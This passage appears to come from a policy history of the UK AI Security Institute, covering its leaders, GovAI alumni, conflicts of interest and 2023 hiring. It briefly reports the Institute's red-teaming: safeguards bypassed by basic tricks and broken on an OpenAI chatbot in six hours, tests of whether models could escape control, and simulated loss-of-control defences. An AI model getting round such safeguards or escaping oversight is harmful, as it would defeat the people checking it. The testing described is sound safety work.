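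In Leung's model, the state, firms and researchers each have their own goals, resources and constraints, which sometimes fit together and sometimes clash. A state needs firms to supply the latest commercial technology, and both invest in the research and markets that produce it. Later the state tries to stop firms and researchers from passing knowledge, talent and products to its adversaries. This puts it in conflict with firms that want to sell abroad and with researchers who are used to sharing their work across borders.

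Leung tested the model on American aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography, dividing the history of each into three phases.

| Phase | Aerospace | Biotechnology | Cryptography | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and promise | 1957–1991 | 1953–1979 | 1970–1980 | 1956–2012 |
| Commercialisation and proliferation | 1992–2000 | 1980–2000 | 1981–1990 | From 2013 |
| Consolidation and contestation | From 2001 | From 2001 | From 1991 | Still to come in 2019 |

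She concluded that the model captured much of this history, though she discussed where the cases departed from it. AI had not yet reached the third phase, so she used the model to predict what would happen next. She expected new laws to constrain AI firms, and governments to press them to serve national security. Some firms would face criticism from the public and their own researchers, while others would willingly sell to the state. Governments would become more eager to control the technology and better able to do so, using tools such as export controls.

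Leung also predicted in 2019 that researchers would lose political influence. At the time, protests by employees at AI companies had led some observers to expect the opposite.

Several of these predictions have held up. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, for example, and the European Union has since passed a law on AI. The prediction about researchers is harder to assess because the Institute has given some of them more influence by making them government officials, which does not fit easily into a model that treats the state and researchers as separate actors.

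All three case studies were also American, which may limit how well Leung's model applies to Britain. The American government can put pressure on firms within its own borders, whereas most of the companies whose models the Institute tests are based in the United States. Under Leung's model, the state would be expected to gain control as AI matured, but three years after its launch the Institute still had to ask these companies for access and depended on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that this access had been under threat.

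The thesis was nevertheless good preparation for the job. Leung argued that global companies had replaced state laboratories as the main source of strategic technology, and that research talent was scarce in such industries. The Taskforce's two most pressing problems in 2023 were getting access to the companies' models and hiring people who could test them.

Matt Clifford, later vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, already knew Leung's thesis. He called it "superb" in January 2021 when he introduced *Jade Leung: What does history tell us about the future of AI?*, a podcast interview with her that lasted more than two hours. There is no evidence that he recommended her to Ian Hogarth in 2023, but he would not have needed GovAI to introduce her.

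### OpenAI and the date of the title

After GovAI, Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. This was probably her most useful earlier post, because few people in government had seen from the inside how a frontier AI company decides what precautions to take. Hogarth later called her a pioneer of safety protocols.

She kept writing with GovAI's researchers. GovAI lists her as a co-author of *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, both from 2023. The second covers the Taskforce's central activity, and she co-wrote it months before she joined. GovAI also lists her as a contributor to the artificial intelligence chapter of *Future Proof*, the 2021 report whose admirers credit it with influencing the national AI strategy. The report was therefore connected to Oxford through one of GovAI's founders as well as through Toby Ord and FHI, though this doesn't strengthen the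 evidence that it influenced the strategy.

Accounts of how Leung entered government differ. Perrigo wrote in TIME that she left OpenAI in October 2023 to become the Institute's chief technology officer. Markson (2025) gave much the same account in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*.

Government reports show that Leung joined the Taskforce before she became chief technology officer. The Taskforce announced her recruitment on 30 October 2023. On 5 February 2024 Hogarth (2024), in *Third progress report*, praised the value she had already created but did not call her chief technology officer. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), from May, lists her appointment among developments since February and confirms that she had joined "in October last year". TIME and Markson seem to have merged her recruitment with her later appointment. The Institute opened on 2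 November 2023, so Leung can't have left OpenAI in October for an existing post there.

### Building the research team

Leung's background was in civil engineering and international relations, whereas chief technology officers usually come from software or machine learning. Perrigo reported in September 2024 that she was hiring staff and overseeing the design of tests for whether AI models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. The Institute was also developing more speculative tests of whether a model could escape its designers' control.

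The Institute had three research directors. Yarin Gal had been there since the Taskforce's first months, and in February 2024 Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield would join Gal. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and is best known for "debate", a proposed method of keeping very capable AI systems in line with human wishes. Hogarth recalled a potential recruit telling him and Nitarshan Rajkumar in July 2023 that they might get some good people but never someone like Irving. Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead research on AI's effects on society.

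David Krueger left after six months and returned to academic work and advocacy. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth now described as a former research director, also left but would collaborate with the Institute in other ways.

The February report was the first to give the number of research staff. There were 23, and the target was 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The report put the team's combined experience of frontier AI at 168 years, up from 150 in November. If that total covers the same 23 people, they averaged a little over seven years each. The team had grown to more than 30 by May, when the Institute announced plans for an office in San Francisco.

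By then the Institute had started to publish its work. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models and found that even basic tricks could get around their built-in safeguards. It released Inspect, its software for such tests, free for anyone to use. By September it had also tested two models before their release, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Leung told Perrigo that the Institute was the best single place for a company to have its models tested across a range of serious risks. She was not a neutral judge, but few other organisations could have made that claim.

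It is difficult to say how much of this was Leung's doing. The Cabinet Office later credited her with a leading role in establishing the Institute and building up its technical research, but it did so when announcing her departure from her main posts, when a government is likely to be generous with praise. Still, she stayed as chief technology officer for more than two years, and none of the three research directors had been in charge of the whole programme.

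### Downing Street and the vice-chair's post

On 15 August 2025 Keir Starmer's government made Leung the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She would report to both Starmer and the Technology Secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the Institute, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). Markson reported that she replaced Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July for personal reasons. Clifford had interviewed her about who would govern AI four and a half years before her appointment.

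The new role was broader than testing models, because the government wanted Leung to help Britain benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later thanked her for securing an AI deal with Ukraine and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for new data centres. The New York Times reported that she had travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, the year before the country opened its own AI security centre.

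Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026. On 23 September the Cabinet Office announced that she would become vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the Prime Minister's new AI Taskforce, and gave personal circumstances as the reason. She would also become a part-time visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. The Cabinet Office did not say how many hours the new government roles involved, but both seem to be advisory. In November the Institute listed no chief technology officer among its leaders.

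### The Institute's move to the Cabinet Office

The Institute had changed departments two months earlier. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as Prime Minister, broke up DSIT in July 2026 and divided its work among other departments. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* gives the Cabinet Office responsibility for the Institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Two days later the Cabinet Office placed the Institute specifically under the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office.

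The Institute's website still named DSIT at the end of November but was evidently out of date, since UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) had called DSIT a scrapped department in August.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake, arguing that spreading its work across three departments with wider responsibilities would make coordination harder. The criticism applies less to the AI Safety Institute than to most of DSIT, because the move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister and kept it in the same department as AI strategy.

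### The other leaders

The Institute has had three directors. Ollie Ilott, the former Downing Street official who had led the Taskforce's staff since 2023, left in 2025 to take charge of AI policy across DSIT. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that he would run the Prime Minister's new taskforce.

Adam Beaumont replaced him on an interim basis in autumn 2025. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, and the UK government's *Interim Director* says he had also led an AI research laboratory and managed crises during major terrorist incidents. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took the choice as a sign that the Institute was concentrating on national security, which fits its change of name from "Safety" to "Security" that February. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026.

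Henry de Zoete, the Institute's present director, advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and led Britain's approach to AI, including the Bletchley summit and the creation of the Institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black were the official representatives for the summit, so de Zoete presumably directed policy from Downing Street while they negotiated. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) says that he earlier advised Michael Gove at the Department for Education and was digital director of the Vote Leave campaign. He also founded a start-up, Look After My Bills.

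De Zoete is a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which is separate from GovAI. Rajkumar also joined the initiative after leaving government.

Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's former head of safety, became chief strategy officer in August 2026. According to his UK government biography, he had entered the civil service through an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds and then the Fast Stream, its graduate training scheme. He had been deputy director of the Institute's research unit, setting its strategy and leading its technical teams. The Institute called him and de Zoete its "Directors" when it published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), although only de Zoete has that title in its list of leaders.

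The scientific leadership has also changed. Irving accepted his job in December 2023, started in April 2024 and later became chief scientist. He announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he would return to California for family reasons and start an AI alignment research nonprofit, while remaining an adviser to the Institute. Pawan Mudigonda, one of the current research directors, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms.

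| Leader | Main post at the Institute | Background | Held a GovAI post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, 2024–26; now vice-chair | AI governance at OpenAI | Yes |
| Ollie Ilott | Director, 2023–25 | Downing Street official | None known |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, 2024–26 | AI safety researcher in industry | None known |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director since 2024 | Oxford neuroscientist | None known |
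| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, 2025–26 | Intelligence official | None known |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since 2026 | Political adviser and entrepreneur | None known |
| Nate Burnikell | Chief strategy officer since 2026 | Career civil servant | None known |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Google DeepMind researcher | None known |

Only one of these eight leaders came through GovAI, or one of ten if Hogarth and Gal are included. At least four of the ten have studied or held a post at Oxford, so a loose definition of an "Oxford" contribution gives a much larger number. In November 2026 GovAI still listed Leung as an affiliate, but none of the Institute's other leaders. A biography could omit an early or very short GovAI post, though this seems unlikely for people with such well-documented careers.

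Many of the 2023 organisers are still on the list. Hogarth chairs the Institute, Leung is his deputy, and de Zoete and Burnikell run it, while Ilott runs the new taskforce that Leung advises. They have worked together, on and off, for three years. Of the five, only Leung had been at GovAI, and she had spent at least two years at OpenAI before joining the others.

### GovAI alumni on the staff

Any count of alumni below the leadership depends on how large the Institute is, and the published figures vary. The AI Security Institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its 100 or more technical staff. The New York Times gave a total of roughly 100 employees in May 2026, which probably covers only the technical staff. When one of the Institute's strategists left that autumn to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, *CAIF Appoints First CEO* said the Institute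 had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" during her two years there. The total is therefore probably in the low hundreds.

Published figures for the institute's funding also differ. The New York Times reported that the government had backed it with £360 million, which must be a total for several years, since its current budget is £66 million a year. The American equivalent was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British institute can also draw on more than £15 million for research grants and has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

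Marie Buhl is the clearest case of a GovAI alumna on the research staff. The AI Security Institute's *Marie Buhl* lists her as a research scientist. She had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, on how entrepreneurs might reduce global risks. According to IAPS's *Marie Buhl*, she then took a GovAI winter fellowship, where she studied how AI developers could provide assurance that a system was safe before releasing it. She later worked as an analyst at IAPS before returning to GovAI as a Research Scholar. According to GovAI's *Marie Buhl*, her work there extended her research on the same subject.

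Buhl took the path GovAI hopes its fellows will take. She arrived new to the field, found a research question that a government body cared about, and later went to work for that body. She still listed GovAI as her affiliation in October 2024, so she probably joined the Institute at least a year after it opened and played no part in the rush of 2023.

Ben Clifford and Claire Dennis also worked at the Institute, in the secretariat for the international scientific report. Beyond these three and Leung, the public record is mostly general statements. GovAI reported that many of its 2024 fellows had already moved into influential roles and named DSIT as one of their employers, but did not say how many went there or whether any joined the Institute. More GovAI alumni are almost certainly on the staff. Even ten would be a small share of an organisation this size, though they could matter more in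 a policy team of 20 than among 100 engineers and scientists.

### Joint research on safety cases

Safety cases, Buhl's subject, were also the main topic of joint research between GovAI and the Institute. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to make a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Such reports are already common in aviation and nuclear power. The approach makes the developer responsible for showing that a system is safe, when a regulator might otherwise have to prove it dangerous. Buhl and colleagues thought that AI companies could use safety cases to check their own decisions and that governments could use them in regulation. They also discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions.

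All five authors gave GovAI as their institution. GovAI collaborated further with the Institute on a second project, a template for one kind of safety case, which GovAI calls a "cyber inability argument". A developer using the template would argue that a model is safe to release because it is not good enough at hacking to significantly increase the risk of cyberattacks.

In an argument of this kind, the developer first shows that the model fails at tasks a serious attacker would need it to do, then argues that a model with these limitations could not add much to the real-world danger. Either step can go wrong, because the testers may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities or may have chosen tasks that real attackers do not need.

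A more basic limitation is that inability arguments stop working as models improve. By May 2026, the New York Times reported, the Institute had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. A developer could hardly argue that such a model was bad at hacking, and would have to rely on safeguards against misuse. The Institute's testers had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

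Irving describes a similar change in the Institute's own work. He helped start a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived in 2024, and at first about 80 per cent of his technical advice concerned safety cases. The Institute later split the team into several groups because different risks needed different methods. For risks such as the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, companies already had defences that the Institute's researchers could try to break. No company yet had defences against losing control of an AI system, so the researchers had to simulate some and attack those. Irving later spent most of his time advising across the research teams.

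The research on safety cases gave the Institute a way to decide which tests were worth running, and probably helped it recruit Buhl. But there is no public evidence that a company has released or withheld a model because of the joint template, and no British law requires companies to produce a safety case.

GovAI and the Institute also organised a conference in November 2024 on the safety frameworks that AI companies had promised at the Seoul summit that May. These frameworks set out how much risk a company considers unacceptable and how it intends to stay below that level. Irving had advised on the technical wording of the promises during his first few days at the Institute. The conference was attended by 100 people from the companies, universities and civil society, and speakers presented 51 papers. GovAI reported that the participants agreed on several points, and it separately gave some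 companies comments on their drafts. The companies wrote their own frameworks, so GovAI and the Institute could only try to persuade them.

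## Conflicts of interest and the narrowness of the network

While the Taskforce was still hiring, journalists began to object that ministers had given government posts to a small circle of people who shared funders, friends and a belief in effective altruism. Members of this movement try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many consider an AI catastrophe one of the worst dangers facing the world. GovAI had close ties to the movement through its largest funder and the charity that was its legal home, but the best-documented complaints concerned people other than GovAI alumni.

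### What the journalists alleged

On 14 September 2023, a week after the Taskforce announced its first advisers and partners, Politico published Laurie Clarke's investigation, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*. Clarke alleged that people who fear an AI disaster had gained influence over the Prime Minister's policy. She connected this with effective altruism and raised concerns about Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC).

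In October, The Citizens, a nonprofit that reports on democracy, data and disinformation, published its own findings on the Taskforce's members. Byline Times published a version for a wider audience, *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The two texts name five people.

| Person | Role in 2023 | What The Citizens alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board and summit representative | Two co-founders of DeepMind had invested in his firm, Entrepreneur First, in 2017 and 2022 |
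| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Google had given his institute, Mila, about $10 million since 2016; he advised ServiceNow, a government supplier |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | He had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and might still have a financial interest in it; he was close to the head of Open Philanthropy |
| David Krueger | Researcher | He had received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |
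| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Nothing specific; The Citizens asked whether the conflict rules for him covered everyone else |

None of the five is known to have held a post at GovAI, and neither text mentions the organisation.

The Citizens accused the Taskforce of being too close to big technology companies, and also of including believers in a movement that regards those companies' products as potentially catastrophic. These accusations are hard to reconcile. The Citizens tried to do so by arguing that talk of a distant apocalypse benefits the companies, because it draws attention away from the harm they already do and helps them shut out competitors. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the researchers were insincere or acting on the companies' behalf.

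The case against Christiano was the strongest. He sat on the advisory board while ARC Evals, part of the organisation he had co-founded, was one of the Taskforce's first partners. The Citizens also reported that in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Christiano worked for OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was advising ARC by 2023. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationships itself, but a department choosing independent advisers should still have taken them into account. It is not known whether Christiano had any say in choosing ARC Evals.

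The other cases are weaker. DeepMind's founders invested in Clifford's firm, which gave him a reason to stay on good terms with them but did not make him a shareholder in DeepMind. Byline Times wrote that Krueger had "personally received" his $2.3 million, which is probably misleading, because academic grants mostly pay for students, staff and equipment. The Citizens did not identify any decision in which one of the five had improperly favoured a company or funder.

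The grants to Krueger, a Taskforce researcher, do support the complaint about narrowness. More than half the money came from Open Philanthropy, which was also GovAI's largest funder. It had given $2.4 million to the institute of Bengio, a Taskforce adviser, and years earlier had funded a company whose models the Taskforce wanted to test. A likely innocent explanation is that few other funders had taken much interest in AI safety before 2023, so the people Open Philanthropy had supported made up a large share of those with relevant experience.

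### How far the objection reaches GovAI

In spring 2024, GovAI expected a new commitment from Open Philanthropy to cover most of its expenses for two years. GovAI's other large donors in 2023 were the Waking Up Foundation, the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor. Small donors gave just over $100,000 of the $4.2 million that GovAI drew on that year.

Staff whose jobs depend on a funder that large may avoid conclusions that would disappoint it, even if nobody asks them to. There is no evidence that this affected GovAI's advice to DSIT, but the memos are private, so outsiders cannot check. GovAI recognised its dependence on a few donors as a weakness and planned to hire a fundraiser, though it described the problem as one of resilience rather than independence.

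GovAI has not said who paid the staff it seconded to DSIT. If GovAI kept paying them, its donors were in effect subsidising the work of a government department. That would be less troubling than if an AI company had paid the staff, but the public would still have an interest in knowing about it.

DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* records one link between GovAI and the Taskforce's leadership. A member of Clifford's family was a GovAI research scholar who had recently been on secondment to the department. The register, last updated in February 2025, does not name the relative or date the secondment. Nothing suggests that Clifford arranged the secondment, and he declared it as the rules require, but the family tie is a closer personal connection to GovAI than anything The Citizens found.

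People from GovAI also moved to AI companies. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up the independent GovAI in 2021, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to Anthropic's president. Emma Bluemke, who had built up the fellowship, later joined Anthropic too. GovAI reported that former fellows had joined Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and listed these jobs alongside those at the Institute as evidence of the programme's success. GovAI's founder had gone to DeepMind, and Jade Leung had spent two years at OpenAI before joining the Taskforce.

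This is to be expected of an organisation that set out to place people in both governments and companies. It also means that an official who came from GovAI might test the models of a company where former colleagues work, which is a good reason to require officials to declare close friendships as well as shares.

### Why dependence on goodwill makes this worse

The Institute cannot force a company to hand over a model. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the Institute and a company disagree about safety. They listed the lack of legal powers over access as one of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

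Without an inspector's legal powers, the Institute can't count on continued access to a company it offends, so it has a reason to be tactful even if nobody on its staff has a conflict of interest. Employees who hope to work for the company later also have a personal reason to be tactful. Such hopes are likely because the Institute's contracts are short and many of its technical staff will need another job within two years. If tact turned into leniency, outsiders might not notice because, as The New York Times reported, the Institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

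The same connections can also improve the tests. Someone who has worked inside a company knows how it tests its own models and where it might have cut corners. The Institute would probably be less effective if it refused to hire such people, and it has so far shown little sign of going easy on their former employers. By May 2026 it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

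Personal connections have not secured the Institute's access to models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the Institute. Hogarth, the Institute's chair, had been an early investor in the company, and Matt Clifford had joined it the week before. Later that month, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The companies restored access after 17 days. Personal ties in London probably have little influence when an American company has to choose between them and its own government.

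### Hogarth's investments

The government can best answer its critics by pointing to the investments Hogarth gave up. DSIT identified four of his investments as directly within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI and two smaller companies, Conjecture and Lakera. He sold all but the Stability AI stake, from which he arranged to receive no personal gain. DSIT set the sale prices at the stakes' June 2023 values, so he could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job.

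Selling his stake in Anthropic was a financial sacrifice for Hogarth. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. Hogarth told the newspaper that he had a mortgage and that selling had been "expensive". He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and out of decisions by his venture capital firm, Plural, about investments within the Institute's scope.

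DSIT did much worse at telling the public about it. In June 2023 the UK government announced the planned sales without naming the companies. When a House of Lords committee asked for details, Munby (2023), then DSIT's most senior official, replied that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the safeguards but that it was too commercially sensitive to publish. DSIT listed the companies in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), which it first published 16 months after appointing him.

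The House of Lords committee questioned Hogarth in public and Munby in private. In its report, *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), it said it was reassured by the government's seriousness and that there was no suggestion of a link between Hogarth's investments, his appointment and later policy changes. But it wanted more openness, including a public statement within six months of any such appointment confirming that safeguards were in place, a deadline DSIT would have missed by ten months.

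Hogarth had a stake in Faculty, one of the Taskforce's contractors. DSIT considered the stake outside the Taskforce's scope, but he sold it anyway, on a date the department does not give. Clifford also owned shares in Faculty, and may have held them when the Taskforce hired the company. He agreed to sell them under the terms of his later post as the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser. There is no evidence that either man influenced the contract, and Hogarth's agreement barred him from doing so.

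The registers also show that Clifford had invested in Plural's fund and in Phasecraft, a quantum software company that Hogarth chairs. The Taskforce's leadership therefore included a circle of London technology investors whom neither GovAI nor effective altruism had brought together.

### Rules for everyone else

Besides DSIT's conflict-of-interest policy, the Frontier AI Taskforce promised to apply the government's business appointment rules to everyone who left it. Those rules can delay a former official's next job or attach conditions to it. The Citizens asked DSIT what the promise meant in practice and whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. DSIT did not answer either question or the general request for comment.

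It may have had good arrangements, but it refused to explain them, so critics had little reason to be reassured. In May 2024 the government added that everyone joining the Institute's research unit had to declare any conflicts, Computer Weekly reported. That is a sensible minimum, although a declaration does not determine what the employee may then work on.

Clifford's later move to Anthropic showed the limits of this approach. He became its managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. He intended to keep chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the public science funder. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials had learned of the job on 31 July 2026. In August, the officials agreed that Clifford could keep both posts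 if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic.

Clifford resigned from ARIA within a week of the public announcement on 2 September, two days after Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). He stayed until 6 November for a handover, during which ARIA was to make no partnerships with Anthropic. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asked ministers whether they would review the rules on moves between senior public posts and technology companies.

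This episode concerned ARIA rather than the Institute, and Clifford had given up his Downing Street job more than a year earlier. Still, officials had treated recusal as enough to solve the problem, and Parliament disagreed. Officials might make the same mistake about a less prominent person leaving the Institute, and outsiders would probably not notice.

### Were there other people to appoint?

The advisory board was broader than its critics implied. The Citizens discussed only three of its seven members, Bengio, Christiano and Clifford. The other four were three national security officials and a doctor, Helen Stokes-Lampard, who had seen conversational AI beginning to affect medical diagnosis. None of these four had an obvious connection to effective altruism.

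But the national security members were government insiders with an interest in many of the same extreme risks, and nobody on the board specialised in discrimination, employment or consumer rights. The Lords committee later suggested that the Institute add ethicists and social scientists to its advisers, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood.

The Taskforce did bring in Divya Siddarth, Saffron Huang and Rumman Chowdhury to work on AI's effects on society, and it had announced the first two before either investigation came out. These appointments are good evidence against the claim that the Taskforce cared only about a distant apocalypse, but weaker evidence of a lasting change, since two of the three were on loan and Chowdhury soon left.

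The government could also argue that it had few people to choose from, which was largely true for researchers able to test frontier models. The Taskforce could not match company salaries, but wrote in its second report, quoted by Computer Weekly, that it could "compete on mission". Recruiting that way can narrow a team's outlook even if nobody in it has a financial conflict or has done a friend a favour, because the people most willing to take a large pay cut to prevent an AI disaster are those who already think one is likely.

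Hogarth and Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that officials needed closer links with industry. The committee agreed, but warned that departments without their own expertise can come to depend on a narrow pool of outsiders. It recommended more technical training for officials and a formal process in which someone is assigned to challenge a policy before ministers adopt it.

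Scarcity is a much weaker justification for the choice of policy staff and advisers than for the choice of engineers. Britain had plenty of lawyers, social scientists and regulators who had worked on AI, some of them employed by organisations such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. GovAI's fellows and scholars mostly competed for policy and advisory work, where the government had more alternatives.

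## Why the government could hire so quickly

DeepMind had been hiring AI researchers in London since 2010, and GovAI had run fellowships since 2019, yet in June 2023 DSIT still had only one frontier AI researcher. These organisations may have made it possible to hire quickly, but something else must have caused hiring to take off that summer.

Between late April and mid-June 2023, the government committed £100 million, set up a unit modelled on the one that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and obtained a promise of early access to AI companies' models. The Prime Minister also took up AI safety personally. The effects of these changes are hard to separate because they came so close together, but the backgrounds of the people hired and the experience of the United States help to distinguish them.

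### Where the named recruits came from

If GovAI's training explains the speed, its alumni should be prominent among the early recruits. The table covers everyone Ian Hogarth named in his four progress reports as joining the work between April 2023 and May 2024, including people on loan or working part-time. It leaves out Hogarth, the advisory board, and people at partner organisations who worked on the Taskforce's projects. Each person is marked "yes" under the place they came from, and also under GovAI if they held an earlier post there. This second rule favours the GovAI explanation.

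| Person and date of joining or announcement | GovAI | Other Oxford post | Other university | AI company | Safety nonprofit | Civil service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar, April 2023 | | | Yes | | | |
| Yarin Gal, September 2023 | | Yes | | | | |
| David Krueger, September 2023 | | | Yes | | | |
| Ollie Ilott, September 2023 | | | | | | Yes |
| Divya Siddarth, September 2023 | | | | | Yes | |
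| Saffron Huang, September 2023 | | | | | Yes | |
| Jade Leung, October 2023 | Earlier post | | | Yes | | |
| Rumman Chowdhury, October 2023 | | | | | Yes | |
| Geoffrey Irving, February 2024 | | | | Yes | | |
| Chris Summerfield, February 2024 | | Yes | | | | |
| **Came directly from** | **0** | **2** | **2** | **2** | **3** | **1** |

None of the ten came directly from GovAI, and Leung had left it two years earlier. The two Oxford academics were scientists. Gal taught computer science at one of the university's colleges (Christ Church, Oxford, *Professor Yarin Gal appointed Research Director of UK AI taskforce*), and Summerfield was a neuroscientist. The "safety nonprofit" label is not quite accurate for the organisations run by Siddarth, Huang and Chowdhury, which focused more on AI's effects on society than on catastrophic risks.

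The table is very incomplete. In the AI Safety Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024), Hogarth counted over 30 technical researchers but named only four research leaders: Gal, Irving, Leung and Summerfield. Even if the total included all four, he left more than 26 researchers unnamed, along with every policy official except Ilott.

The omissions are also not random, because Hogarth was trying to attract researchers and named people whose reputations would impress them. Naming a recent GovAI fellow in a policy job would not have helped. The reports do not mention Ben Clifford, who managed the international scientific report, and adding him would raise the number who came directly from GovAI from none to one. The table is therefore good evidence about senior research posts but poor evidence about junior policy posts.

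The explanation fits the evidence better if it includes groups other than GovAI. Hogarth listed five previous workplaces for his unnamed researchers, three of which were American groups specialising in AI safety. Many recruits had evidently been preparing for this kind of work before the government offered it, but mostly in technical research groups.

The government also had its own small scheme, the No10 Innovation Fellowship. According to the fellowship's *Meet Our Fellows*, it has brought 14 technologists into government from large technology companies, start-ups and academia, and the Institute is one of the bodies they have worked with. *Meet Our Fellows* doesn't give the number who worked with the Institute or the dates, so the scheme probably accounts for a few people at most.

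### The Prime Minister and the company heads

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. The fullest account is TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies partly on two people with knowledge of the meeting. After a polite discussion of AI's economic benefits, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a statement that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit and persuaded each of them to let the Taskforce test new models before release. TIME reports that no other country had such an agreement with these companies.

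TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech of 12 June, around 22 May, which is about a week before the statement became public on 30 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or TIME's sources may have combined two conversations. The promise is not in doubt, because Sunak announced it in the June speech.

A junior minister would probably not have got the same result. Ritchie and colleagues note that Sunak had extensive connections in Silicon Valley, and the company heads had good reason to keep a prime minister happy. Sunak's support also helped the Taskforce get senior staff and computing power, which departments normally struggle to get. Hogarth thanked Sunak for releasing Ilott, one of the most senior officials in his private office, and the Taskforce worked with Downing Street's data science team to give its researchers computing power.

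The Taskforce existed before the meeting, but safety research became a priority only afterwards. That research created the need for people who could test frontier models.

The Institute kept growing after Sunak lost office in July 2024. It had over 30 technical researchers that May and now has more than 100 technical staff. His backing is a good explanation for how the hiring began, but later governments deserve some credit for continuing it.

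### How closely the Taskforce followed the vaccine unit

The government set up the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020 to secure COVID-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it and reported to the Prime Minister. Ritchie and colleagues write that the AI taskforce built on the Vaccine Taskforce's success and operating model. Like Bingham, Hogarth was a venture capitalist brought in from outside government, with access to the Prime Minister and a small team working on one urgent problem.

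Some people wanted the government to copy the vaccine unit more closely. On 13 June 2023, five days before Hogarth's appointment, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, published a report by Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, argued that the civil service had struggled with COVID-19 and new technology, and that the AI taskforce needed protection from its usual procedures. They recommended that:

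- the head of the taskforce report directly to the Prime Minister;
- the government give it freedoms like those of the Vaccine Taskforce, by legislation if necessary;
- it build its own team rather than inherit existing units;
- it have strong protection from the Treasury's normal way of assessing spending.

Some of this happened. Hogarth built a new team, but he reported to both Sunak and Donelan, and the Treasury kept its usual controls. Five days is very little time for a report to affect an appointment, so ministers had probably already settled the reporting line.

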